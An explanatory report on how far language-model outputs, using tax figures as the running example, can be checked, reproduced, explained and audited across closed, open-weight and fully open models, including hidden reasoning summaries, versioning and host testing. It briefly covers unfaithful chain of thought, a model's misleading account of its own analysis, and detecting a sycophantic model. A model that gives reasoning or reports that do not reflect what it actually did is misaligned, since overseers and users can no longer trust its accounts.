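# Explaining, reproducing and auditing the reasoning of closed and open-weight language models

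## What a language model computes and why it is called a black box

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies by running that computation repeatedly. Many people now ask them questions with a definite numerical answer, and the replies tend to include steps that look like working. The model generates those steps the same way it generates the rest of the reply, and they may or may not describe what produced the number. Anyone who has to defend the number later needs to know whether they do.

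A taxpayer might give a language model her wages, filing status and deductions and ask how much income tax she owes. The model returns a figure and a written calculation. She, her accountant or the tax authority may later have to account for every dollar of that figure, even if the dispute is only about whether she owes $2,789 or $2,792.

### From a question to an answer

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English text are whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers breaks into 27 tokens.

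The program first turns each token of the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the network design behind most current models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). Attention lets an amount early in the question affect what the network computes at the word "tax" forty words later.

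Both steps consist of multiplying and adding, and the network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, all learned during training, not chosen by programmers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in billions of tokens of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, to match human preferences and, most recently, to solve problems with a checkable answer. The weights stay fixed when someone asks the trained model a question. Different text produces different activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute on the way to an output.

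At the end of the stack the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With u for the logits and τ for a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the opening "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words:

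| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The next step is to pick one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "all". It is also called temperature zero because the top token's probability climbs towards 1 as τ falls, as the table shows. If the context and the probabilities are identical, greedy decoding gives the same string every time. It also produces dull, repetitive prose, so chat products usually sample instead, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. At τ = 1, sampling would pick "all" a little less than half the time. This randomness alone can make two runs of the same tax question differ.

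In the textbook's example, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all". The model then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the whole computation again, repeating this until it produces a token that marks the end. Each pass takes in everything written so far, so a wrong digit in the third line of a calculation becomes part of the input for the fourth.

A reasoning model uses the same loop to write a chain of thought, a run of intermediate steps, before its final answer. Training for this relies on problems whose answers software can check. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a man buys two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, and the model writes out 32, then 16, then the answer, 48. Writing the steps can help because each intermediate result is then in the context, where the model can use it to generate later tokens. But the training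 signal depends on the answer, and nothing in the loop forces the steps to be faithful, that is, to reflect what actually led the model to its answer.

### Formulas and weights

In a spreadsheet that computes the same tax, by contrast, clicking on the cell that holds the total shows its formula. The formula refers to cells for taxable income and the rate, which contain their own formulas or typed entries. A tax engine, the conventional software inside tax-preparation products, is larger, but it also consists of rules that a programmer wrote and can trace to specific lines of code. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a briefing from the American law firm Debevoise, says such software has an "if-X then-Y nature", which means that a reviewer with enough time can follow each input along its branch to the output.

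The briefing is only partly right that language models cannot be traced this way because their outputs are probabilistic. Chance enters only when the token is drawn, and greedy decoding removes it. Everything before the draw is ordinary arithmetic, and anyone with the weights could in principle print every multiplication. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the printout for a single token would run to hundreds of billions of lines, none with a label such as "standard deduction" or "12% bracket". The spreadsheet is easier to follow because people already have names for its intermediate quantities.

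### Two senses of "black box"

People call language models black boxes for two reasons that are easily confused. A function may be proprietary, so that outsiders have no access to it, or it may be too complicated for any human to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this distinction. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) had drawn a similar one between corporate or state secrecy and the opacity that comes from the scale and character of machine-learning algorithms, and had added technical illiteracy as a further source. Illiteracy is the least serious of these for a taxpayer, because she can hire someone to read a spreadsheet formula she doesn't understand. But no accountant or engineer can work out her tax by reading a model's weights.

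A system can be secret without being very complex. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is closed to outsiders, but according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. An open-weight language model, by contrast, is complex, but anyone can download its weights.

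Researchers blur this distinction by using "black box" to describe access to a model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency in language models, reserves the term "black boxes" for closed-weight models and contrasts them with open ones. Auditors use "black-box access" more narrowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs without inspecting its weights, activations or intermediate computations.

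Closed products hide other components as well as the model's weights. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that such a product may combine the language model with a system prompt (instructions that the provider adds before the user's text without showing them), filters, web search, a calculator and hidden reasoning. An outsider who gets a correct tax figure from the product cannot tell which component produced it. With an open-weight model, the user can run a known version of the network alone and see the full set of probabilities for every token.

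Publishing the weights therefore removes much of the secrecy but does much less to make a model understandable, as some experiments from late 2026 illustrate. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read the raw weights of a small network as plain text and name the video game that the network played. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the work, and Astra named the game in all 12 attempts. The paper also found that this was mostly a matter of reading the network's input layer, whose weights record where each kind of object appears on the board. Working out how a network plays requires more, but it was possible for one network that Astra itself had written for the game Breakout, using only 815 of 20,486 available weights as something close to on/off switches.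 That network is not a black box in either sense, since its weights were available and two models, working separately and without running it, translated it back into short programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested.

Ordinary training produces less tidy networks. A trained Breakout network of the same shape uses nearly all its weights, most of them small. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had invented, Astra worked out where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Liu and Yang found Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Llama 3.1 405B has more than a hundred million times as many weights as the larger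 of these.

These tests cover only one way of reading a model, in which a language model works mainly from a printout, and other ways do better. According to the summary of the MIT study in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts to identify a sycophantic language model (one trained to flatter the user) from weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs when it had a tool for inspecting attention. Researchers can also recover parts of a mechanism by running an open-weight model and recording its activations. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some obscurity will always remain. The Breakout network is a small counterexample, but nobody has produced one the size of a working chat assistant.

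Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models partway through and then asked each model whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. A simple classifier using the activations could tell whether the computation had been altered with 75% to 95.8% accuracy, so the information was inside the network but did not reach the reply.

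### Checking, reproducing, explaining, auditing

Someone who says that a model's tax figure needs to be "explainable" may want any of four things:

- Checking is finding out whether the answer is right. It takes an independent calculation and nothing from inside the model.
- Reproducing is obtaining the same output again from the same model, input and settings.
- Explaining is identifying what in the computation caused this output, so that a change to the cause would have changed the figure.
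- Auditing is examining a record of what went in, what ran, what came out and who reviewed it, and judging from that record whether the result has proper support.

Whether a model is closed or open-weight matters far more for some purposes than for others. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models sufficient for producing a solution that someone can verify, such as a mathematical proof. For research into mechanism, they consider closed models insufficient and open-weight models only sometimes sufficient, because the question may also require training data or code. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a related view in the philosophy of science, that one can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings. For example, an accountant can check a tax return prepared by a model by recomputing it by hand, without knowing how the model works.

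A wrong answer can be reproducible. Suppose the most probable continuation of the taxpayer's question uses last year's standard deduction. With greedy decoding and identical probabilities, every run gives the same wrong tax, so agreement among the runs is not evidence about tax law. A wrong answer can also be fully explained. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model from Anthropic, also wrote a Breakout network for Goworek and colleagues, which scored 1 while Astra's best scored over 500. The programs translated from the Opus network matched both its good moves and its mistakes in every position tested.

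The opposite failure, a correct answer with a misleading explanation, is harder to notice because people are less likely to question a correct answer. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, and asked what data had trained them. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the dataset correctly with at least 90% confidence. It cited a real pattern in the output layer that separates the vehicle classes from the animal classes. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude found the split in its new place but misidentified every class pair it interpreted, because it used the names from CIFAR-10's usual order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, leaving a network that classified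 at about chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Claude's arithmetic and first answer were correct, but its account of what the outputs meant came at least partly from familiarity with a famous dataset. Most of these tests were single runs on one model, so they show that this failure can occur but give little evidence of how often it does.

Rudin gives an older example from the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that tracked the COMPAS scores and included race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can match the scores closely while using inputs that COMPAS does not use. Readers could make the same mistake if they see plausible tax working beside a correct total and assume it shows how the total was calculated.

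Auditing is also different from explaining. The lawyers at Debevoise made the cover picture for their briefing with ChatGPT and could produce the date, the first prompt, each revision and the name of the person who approved the result, but they had almost no idea why the model had used that font. A reviewer could audit the process from those records without knowing what caused the model to produce that image. By contrast, if a taxpayer has a correct figure but no saved prompt, model version or output, her accountant can check the number but can't audit the process that produced it.

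## Finding out what can be inspected in closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of a run an accountant can examine depends on how the taxpayer accessed the model. If she typed her question into a chat app, or used tax software that sends questions through the provider's programming interface (API), she used a closed model, whose weights stay on the provider's computers. An open-weight model can run on the user's own machine, but it usually comes without its training data or full training code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

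### What each kind of access shows

The table compares the four routes as of late 2026. OpenAI developed gpt-oss, the open-weight example, and the Allen Institute for AI developed OLMo, the fully open one.

| | Chat app (ChatGPT, Claude) | Programming interface (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7) | Open-weight model (gpt-oss) | Fully open model (OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
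| Raw chain of thought | No, at most a summary | No, but a summary and an encrypted copy | Yes | Yes, if the model writes one |
| Token probabilities | No | For some models, the likeliest tokens only | All | All |
| System prompt | Mostly hidden | The developer writes one; the provider may add to it | The user controls all of it | The user controls all of it |
| Activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
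| Weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Power to intervene and rerun | Reword the question | Also change the system prompt, tools and reasoning effort | Also change activations and weights | Also change the training data and retrain |

Most chat products keep the system prompt hidden, and Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few whose provider publishes any part of it. Through an API, the developer writes the system prompt, but the model may also receive text the developer didn't send. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the service adds the thinking settings and the effort level (how much work the model should put into a reply) to the prompt. Tax software that logs everything it sends therefore has an incomplete record of the model's input.

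Token probabilities can show that a model nearly gave a different answer. Suppose the model gave the ending 789 a probability of 0.51 and the ending 792 a probability of 0.47. The taxpayer would see only $2,789, with no sign that $2,792 was almost as likely. Michaelov and colleagues found that some APIs return probabilities for the text the model wrote, but they knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that let users look up the probability of any token they chose or see the whole distribution. Pydantic, a maker of programming libraries, documents a setting for xAI's Grok models that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. That would be enough to reveal the near-tie in this example, but the list might leave out a much less likely figure that a user wanted to check.

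Asking a model how sure it is doesn't substitute for seeing its output probabilities. The model has no direct access to those probabilities, so "I am 95% confident" is generated text, and the number may not match them.

The last row of the table matters most for explanation in the sense used earlier, which requires that changing the cause changes the figure. A user of a closed model can change the question, for example by raising the wages by $100, and see whether the tax changes as it should, but she can do much less to the model itself. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) as unsupported for that model. A developer using Claude Opus 5.5 cannot turn off the reasoning to see whether the answer stays the same without it. Someone running an open-weight model can stop the computation partway, replace one set of activations and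 let it continue, which is how researchers trace arithmetic inside a network.

### What closed providers return in place of the reasoning

The chain of thought is the natural place to look for how a reasoning model reached its answer, but none of the big closed providers releases it. When Claude Opus 5.5 reasons before answering, the API returns a block with an empty text field and a "signature", a long string of characters that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. Developers can request a summary in place of the empty field, but Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the model that answered never receives it. Anthropic charges for every token of the original reasoning, so developers can tell from the bill how long it was.

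A summary can easily pass for the real thing. Anthropic's own example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summarised thinking reads:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

This is a complete and correct use of Euclid's algorithm. It is a second model's summary of the first model's steps, though a reader would naturally take it for the steps themselves. If the first model had tried something else, or had made a mistake and corrected it, the summary might not have mentioned it. An accountant reading summarised tax working can likewise check whether the lines are right, but can't tell what the summariser left out.

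OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, all return encrypted data about a model's reasoning and can supply a readable summary. OpenAI includes a summary only if the developer requests one, and may require an organisation to verify its identity before using summaries with the latest models. Its API also returns encrypted reasoning that a developer can send back but cannot read. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, every reasoning step carries an encrypted signature, while the summary appears only if the developer has enabled it and can be empty when the model reasoned very little. Grok 4.7 returns encrypted reasoning with every response from its main API and can also supply a summary, according to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*.

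Users of earlier Grok models on Google's cloud service get less than that. Google's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes a response that includes a count of the reasoning tokens but no field for the reasoning itself.

The encrypted copies exist so that a conversation can continue. The developer keeps a block that only the provider can read and sends it back with the next question. The provider then decrypts it, and the model continues from where it stopped. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the session logs on his own computer for Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text beside it.

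This secrecy is fairly recent, at least at Anthropic. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that summaries began with the Claude 4 models. Opus 5.5 and several other recent models may also refuse if users try to get around the summaries by asking for the internal reasoning in the reply. The API labels this refusal "reasoning_extraction". Users can still ask for a worked tax calculation, because the working is then part of the answer, but the model writes that working for the reader, and it need not match the hidden reasoning that came before it.

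The providers say little about why they withhold the original reasoning. Anthropic mentions only "preventing misuse". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an older guide to the o3 and o4-mini models, cites safety. OpenAI's current guide is more specific about a related rule. The API discards encrypted reasoning when a customer moves it to another organisation or another family of models, which OpenAI lists among its safeguards against distillation (training one model on the output of another). Readable reasoning would give a competitor better training material than a summary would, so providers probably withhold it partly for commercial protection. Google and SpaceXSI describe their summaries but give no reason for withholding the original.

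Safety can't always be a reason to hide raw reasoning, since OpenAI also publishes a model that reveals it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host this model to return the raw chain of thought with the response unless the request excludes it. According to the guide, OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". OpenAI may see more risk in exposing the reasoning of its strongest models than that of a weaker one, but it doesn't make that argument there.

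Anyone who runs gpt-oss or another open-weight reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, on their own machine can save the complete chain of thought, because the reasoning tokens come out of the same loop as the answer. If they use someone else's server, the host decides what to pass on. It takes experiments to determine whether the saved text is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Which conclusions each kind of model supports

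Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers can conclude little from experiments on a closed model. They consider API access little better than a chat window because, in their view, the extra information that providers supply doesn't generally remove the three main difficulties they identify.

The versioning problem is that past results can help predict future ones only if the model's name still refers to the same system. Providers update their products, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old models, after which nobody can repeat work done on them. Downloaded weights don't change, but Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to note the date and source of the download and keep a copy, since the publisher could replace or remove the files.

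Outsiders have difficulty telling which component of a closed product produced an answer, which the paper calls the credit assignment problem. Some of the causes are subtler than a hidden prompt or a calculator. Providers generally don't disclose how the product picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a filter may alter the text after the model has finished. The paper finds no reliable way for users to solve the problem. A provider could solve it by hosting the model without the product's other components, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3.

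The third, the information restriction problem, is that researchers can't answer many reasonable questions from text alone. In an example from the paper, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. A model that has learned some everyday physics should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most probable word. A researcher with the full distribution can compare the two probabilities. A tax researcher could compare the probabilities of this year's and last year's standard deductions in the same way. A closed model that outputs only its most probable word doesn't allow these comparisons.

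The paper then sets out which aims survive these problems:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a candidate answer that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
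| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

The third row is less strict than the paper's text, which describes credit assignment as a threat to evaluation too. The two are consistent if the evaluation is of the whole product and not the network inside it. For someone with a tax question, the whole product is often the right thing to evaluate. A tax authority that wants to know what advice people get from ChatGPT should test ChatGPT with all its hidden parts, and Michaelov and colleagues agree that closed products are the right subject for that kind of research.

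Their argument is about generalising, which many practical uses don't require. A taxpayer with one figure for her accountant to check falls under the second row, where a closed model does as well as an open one. The argument does apply when a firm says "this model gets returns like these right", because that claim covers future runs.

The paper's strict division between closed and open models also leaves out some differences among closed models. OpenAI says its named snapshots lock in a version of a model so that it behaves consistently, which is part of what Michaelov and colleagues ask for. This can amount to little, though, as the only snapshot listed on the page for GPT-6 Astra has the same name as the model. API users also have more control than chat users. For instance, they can leave out web search and the calculator, which rules out some possible sources of an answer but doesn't establish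 where it came from.

Michaelov and colleagues anticipate the objection that only closed models may be good enough for the job. They reply that nobody can fairly compare a closed model with others under present conditions, so reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model. This seems right as a warning to researchers, but it is less convincing as advice to an accounting firm, which can test candidate systems on a few hundred old returns whose correct tax it already knows. The scores would describe whole products over a short period, and the firm would have to repeat the test whenever a provider changed something, but they would still be evidence. If a closed system made half as many errors as the best open-weight one, the firm would have to accept more errors to use a model it could inspect.

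The paper answers the objection about cost by arguing that cheap access is no help if the resulting conclusions are unreliable. It adds that free software has made open-weight models easier to run and that commercial hosts now offer them at low prices. Its claim that all of these hosts resolve the versioning problem seems too generous, because it also lists quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits), hardware and software versions among the things that can alter a model's behaviour, and a host can change any of them without telling the customer. A customer who rents an open-weight model does know which weights the host claims to run and, unlike the customer of a closed model, can download those weights and compare the results.

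### What open weights leave out

Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source". Marcus objects to this in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, written in response to a *New York Times* report on a model that Meta had just released. Readers can learn how open-source software works by reading its source code. The publisher of an open-weight model releases the weights that training produced, but normally withholds the raw training data, how it prepared that data, and the exact algorithms and settings it used in training. The two terms are also confused in research papers. Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and other SoTA*, set out to distinguish them but give Meta's Llama as an example of each.

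The effect of not having a model's training text depends on what someone wants to do. In one of Marcus's examples, a developer who wants a model to reason about statutes might wish to remove court-made common law from the training text first, so that the model doesn't mix the two. She can't do this with an open-weight model because she has no training text to filter. Nor can a regulator check the data for bias. A scientist can't find out how much of a model's output repeats its training text, which Marcus considers arguably the central question in AI.

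A model that gives a tax figure of $2,789 may have worked it out from the wages and the brackets, or its training text may have included a worked example with the same wages and the same answer. If the model recalled the example, its correct answer gives the taxpayer no evidence of how it would handle a slightly different income. Someone with only the weights can get some evidence of which happened by changing the wages and studying the activations, but cannot search the training text for the example.

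Open-weight models can support some proper science, so Marcus goes too far when he says they can't. Michaelov and colleagues list them in their table as sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, and researchers have learned a good deal about how networks do arithmetic by studying weights without seeing the training data. Marcus's criticism does apply to questions about where a model's behaviour came from, which require a fully open model. Michaelov and colleagues name the OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM families as fully open. Marcus also names OLMo, along with Nvidia's Nemotron.

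With OLMo, an accountant's technical colleague could search the training text for a sentence from the model's answer, such as one that states the standard deduction. If the sentence appeared on a web page about an earlier tax year, that would be a good lead on why the model used the wrong amount. It would not be proof, because the search only finds text the model could have learned from, and thousands of other pages may have contributed to the same output. Finding no match wouldn't show that the model calculated the figure, since it may have learned the same fact in other words.

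Better evidence requires more of the materials in a fully open release. Checkpoints show whether the model gave the outdated deduction before or after training reached a particular batch of documents. The most direct test is to remove the suspect pages, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this only with a fully open release, and they have to pay for the second training run. Two runs on identical data can also differ by chance, so Michaelov and colleagues point to the value of repeating training with different random starting points, which adds to the expense. That expense would be absurd for a dispute over one tax return, but it might make sense for a research group studying why models prefer outdated tax rules.

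Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*, reports that many developers think a model needs its training data to count as open source, while others wonder whether distributing such large datasets is feasible. Marcus suspects that the data is also withheld to keep outsiders from seeing how much of the text was under copyright.

### The cost of looking inside, and access on someone else's terms

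Someone who is allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight, so it takes eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Recording activations takes more memory. Quantising the weights to one byte each would halve the memory they need, but it would also change the numbers the network calculates with, so an accountant who studies a quantised copy may be studying a slightly different network from the one that produced her client's figure.

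Researchers can use shared hardware instead. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, run widely used open-weight models and give researchers free access to the internal states, which they can read and alter with a tool called NNsight. This removes most of the expense of academic work on the models these services host. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider makes internal states available, and closed models are the ones most taxpayers use.

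A closed provider could still give selected outsiders more than what auditors call black-box access, which is the minimum an auditor can work with. It could share the system prompt, activations or raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. The provider may also be able to recover the reasoning later. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature to rebuild the original thinking whenever a developer sends it back, and SpaceXSI keeps reasoning traces on its own servers in some configurations. If tax software had saved the encrypted block along with the answer, a cooperative provider could in principle show an auditor what the model wrote before it reached $2,789.

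The taxpayer can't count on that. McCanna writes that customers with an enterprise agreement can get Claude's full thinking, but Anthropic's guide for developers describes no such arrangement. An auditor given access would see only what the provider agreed to show, and might not be free to publish it. The taxpayer's own accountant, who has no such agreement, would have to trust the auditor's findings. With an open-weight model, she could hire any competent engineer to repeat the examination.

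## Fixing the model version and recording the run

An engineer who repeats the taxpayer's question must also repeat the conditions under which the model first answered it, because the wording is only one of the things that determine the figure. If the provider updates the model between two runs, and the first gives $2,789 and the second $2,792, nobody can tell whether the update or chance changed the answer.

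### What has to stay the same

The model's input includes text that the user may never see or may forget. Some chat products adapt their replies to a user's past conversations, which Michaelov and colleagues list among the ways a closed model's behaviour can change. If a taxpayer once mentioned that she was married, she and her accountant might therefore get different figures when they ask the same question from their own accounts. Search results change too, so a useful record contains the text the model retrieved as well as the link. The date matters because "this year's tax" refers to a different tax year after 1 January.

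OpenAI lets a developer continue a conversation by sending the ID of the previous response, but the instructions sent with that response don't carry over. Developers can therefore lose track of which of their instructions the model received at a given turn. Tax software should log the system prompt at every turn and record when it sent none.

Users of closed models also have less control over decoding than they once did. In the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two others that restrict which tokens the model can sample, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests that include any of these settings now fail, so users cannot request greedy decoding from Claude Opus 5.5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an error message showing that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. Users can still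 adjust reasoning effort, within limits. OpenAI lets developers turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra.

The remaining conditions, which concern the arithmetic, are the weights, the number format that stores them, the inference software, and the hardware. With an open-weight model, the engineer can identify the weights by a file hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does. Closed providers rarely disclose the number format, software, or hardware.

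| Condition | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model at a commercial host | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Host | User |
| System prompt | Developer; provider may add text | Developer; host may add text | User |
| Memory and earlier messages | Developer (in a chat app, provider and user) | Developer | User |
| Choice of tools | Developer | Developer | User |
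| Web search results | Search service | Search service | Search service, unless the user saved them |
| Decoding settings | Often the provider | Developer, if the host allows it | User |
| Reasoning effort | Developer, from the levels on offer | Developer, if the model has levels | User, if the model has levels |
| Number format, software, hardware | Provider | Host | User |

### How a named model changes

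The model name in a log may refer to a fixed snapshot or be an alias that the provider can later point at a different model. For example, OpenAI says that the alias gpt-5.6 sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Snapshot names used to be easy to recognise because they contained a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the snapshot list in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* has no dated name.

Anthropic has also stopped putting dates in its model names, but its *Model IDs and versioning* is clearer about what the new names mean. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, each undated name refers to one snapshot, whose weights the company doesn't change. The earlier name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. Although the names look alike, an auditor can therefore identify a fixed version from claude-sonnet-4-6 in a log, but not from claude-sonnet-4-5.

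A provider's service can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change under the same model name, occasionally causing small differences in behaviour. A provider can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, when serving the model. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 record that text from Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5 carries one. Sonnet 4.6 text may lack it if the request changed the temperature, which suggests that the watermark works through sampling. An accountant comparing Opus 4.7 answers from different months should therefore record the dates as well as the model name.

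A model's score can change between versions even if its ability hasn't. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Michaelov and colleagues, scores on a test of whether a number is prime differed by up to 60% between versions. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the models' behaviour had changed, not their ability. For example, if every number in a test is prime, a model whose old version always answers "prime" and whose new version always answers "not prime" will drop from 100% to zero, although neither version can tell primes from other numbers. Similarly, a new version that rounds at a different step could change a tax figure by a few dollars without being better or worse at arithmetic. The two GPT-3.5 versions in the study are no longer available.

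### How a model disappears

Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew the model on 30 November. Requests to Anthropic that name it now return an error. A taxpayer who had used it for a tax return due in mid-April 2026 had less than eight months to repeat the question, but a tax authority might not ask about that return for another year or more.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months for most models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. The alias gpt-5 and the dated snapshot stop working on the same day, so choosing a snapshot protects a user from unannounced version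 changes but not from retirement. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working when their base model does.

Stored prompts can disappear as well. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompts, which are kept on its servers, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own code. A firm that had logged only a prompt's ID would lose its record of what the model received.

A developer may keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a version Anthropic has retired may stay available there a little longer. OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for customers who need a model after its shutdown. A large accounting firm might be able to afford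 that, but an individual taxpayer would have to rely on whatever she saved at the time.

Commercial hosts drop open-weight models too. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists Claude Opus 4 and both sizes of gpt-oss with the same date, 1 May. Unlike Claude Opus 4 users, gpt-oss users can download the weights or go to another host.

### The same weights at different hosts

A new host may run the model differently, for example by quantising the weights to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such differences that needs only the text a service returns. The user collects replies to the same prompts from the host and from a reference, such as the published weights running on a machine they control. The test then checks whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain.

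The measure compares replies token by token. If k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which replies y and y′ have the same token, then, apart from a scaling factor,

distance = average k within the reference + average k within the host − 2 × average k between them.

Suppose a reply is a single token. The reference gives 789 with probability 0.8 and 792 with probability 0.2, while the host gives each half the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two host replies match with probability 0.50, as do one reference reply and one host reply. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18, whereas identical distributions would give zero. To test whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the user can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original sets.

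Gao and colleagues first tried the test on their own modifications of five open-weight models. They used 25 short Wikipedia passages as prompts, sampled an average of ten continuations of each, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. Across quantised and watermarked versions, the median power, meaning the share of trials in which the test detected a real change, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a separate experiment, it detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. When they substituted a completely different model, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

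In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. A service failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights, and 11 failed. Perplexity failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. At the time, only Fireworks AI and Together.ai disclosed any changes that could affect the output. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test, and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

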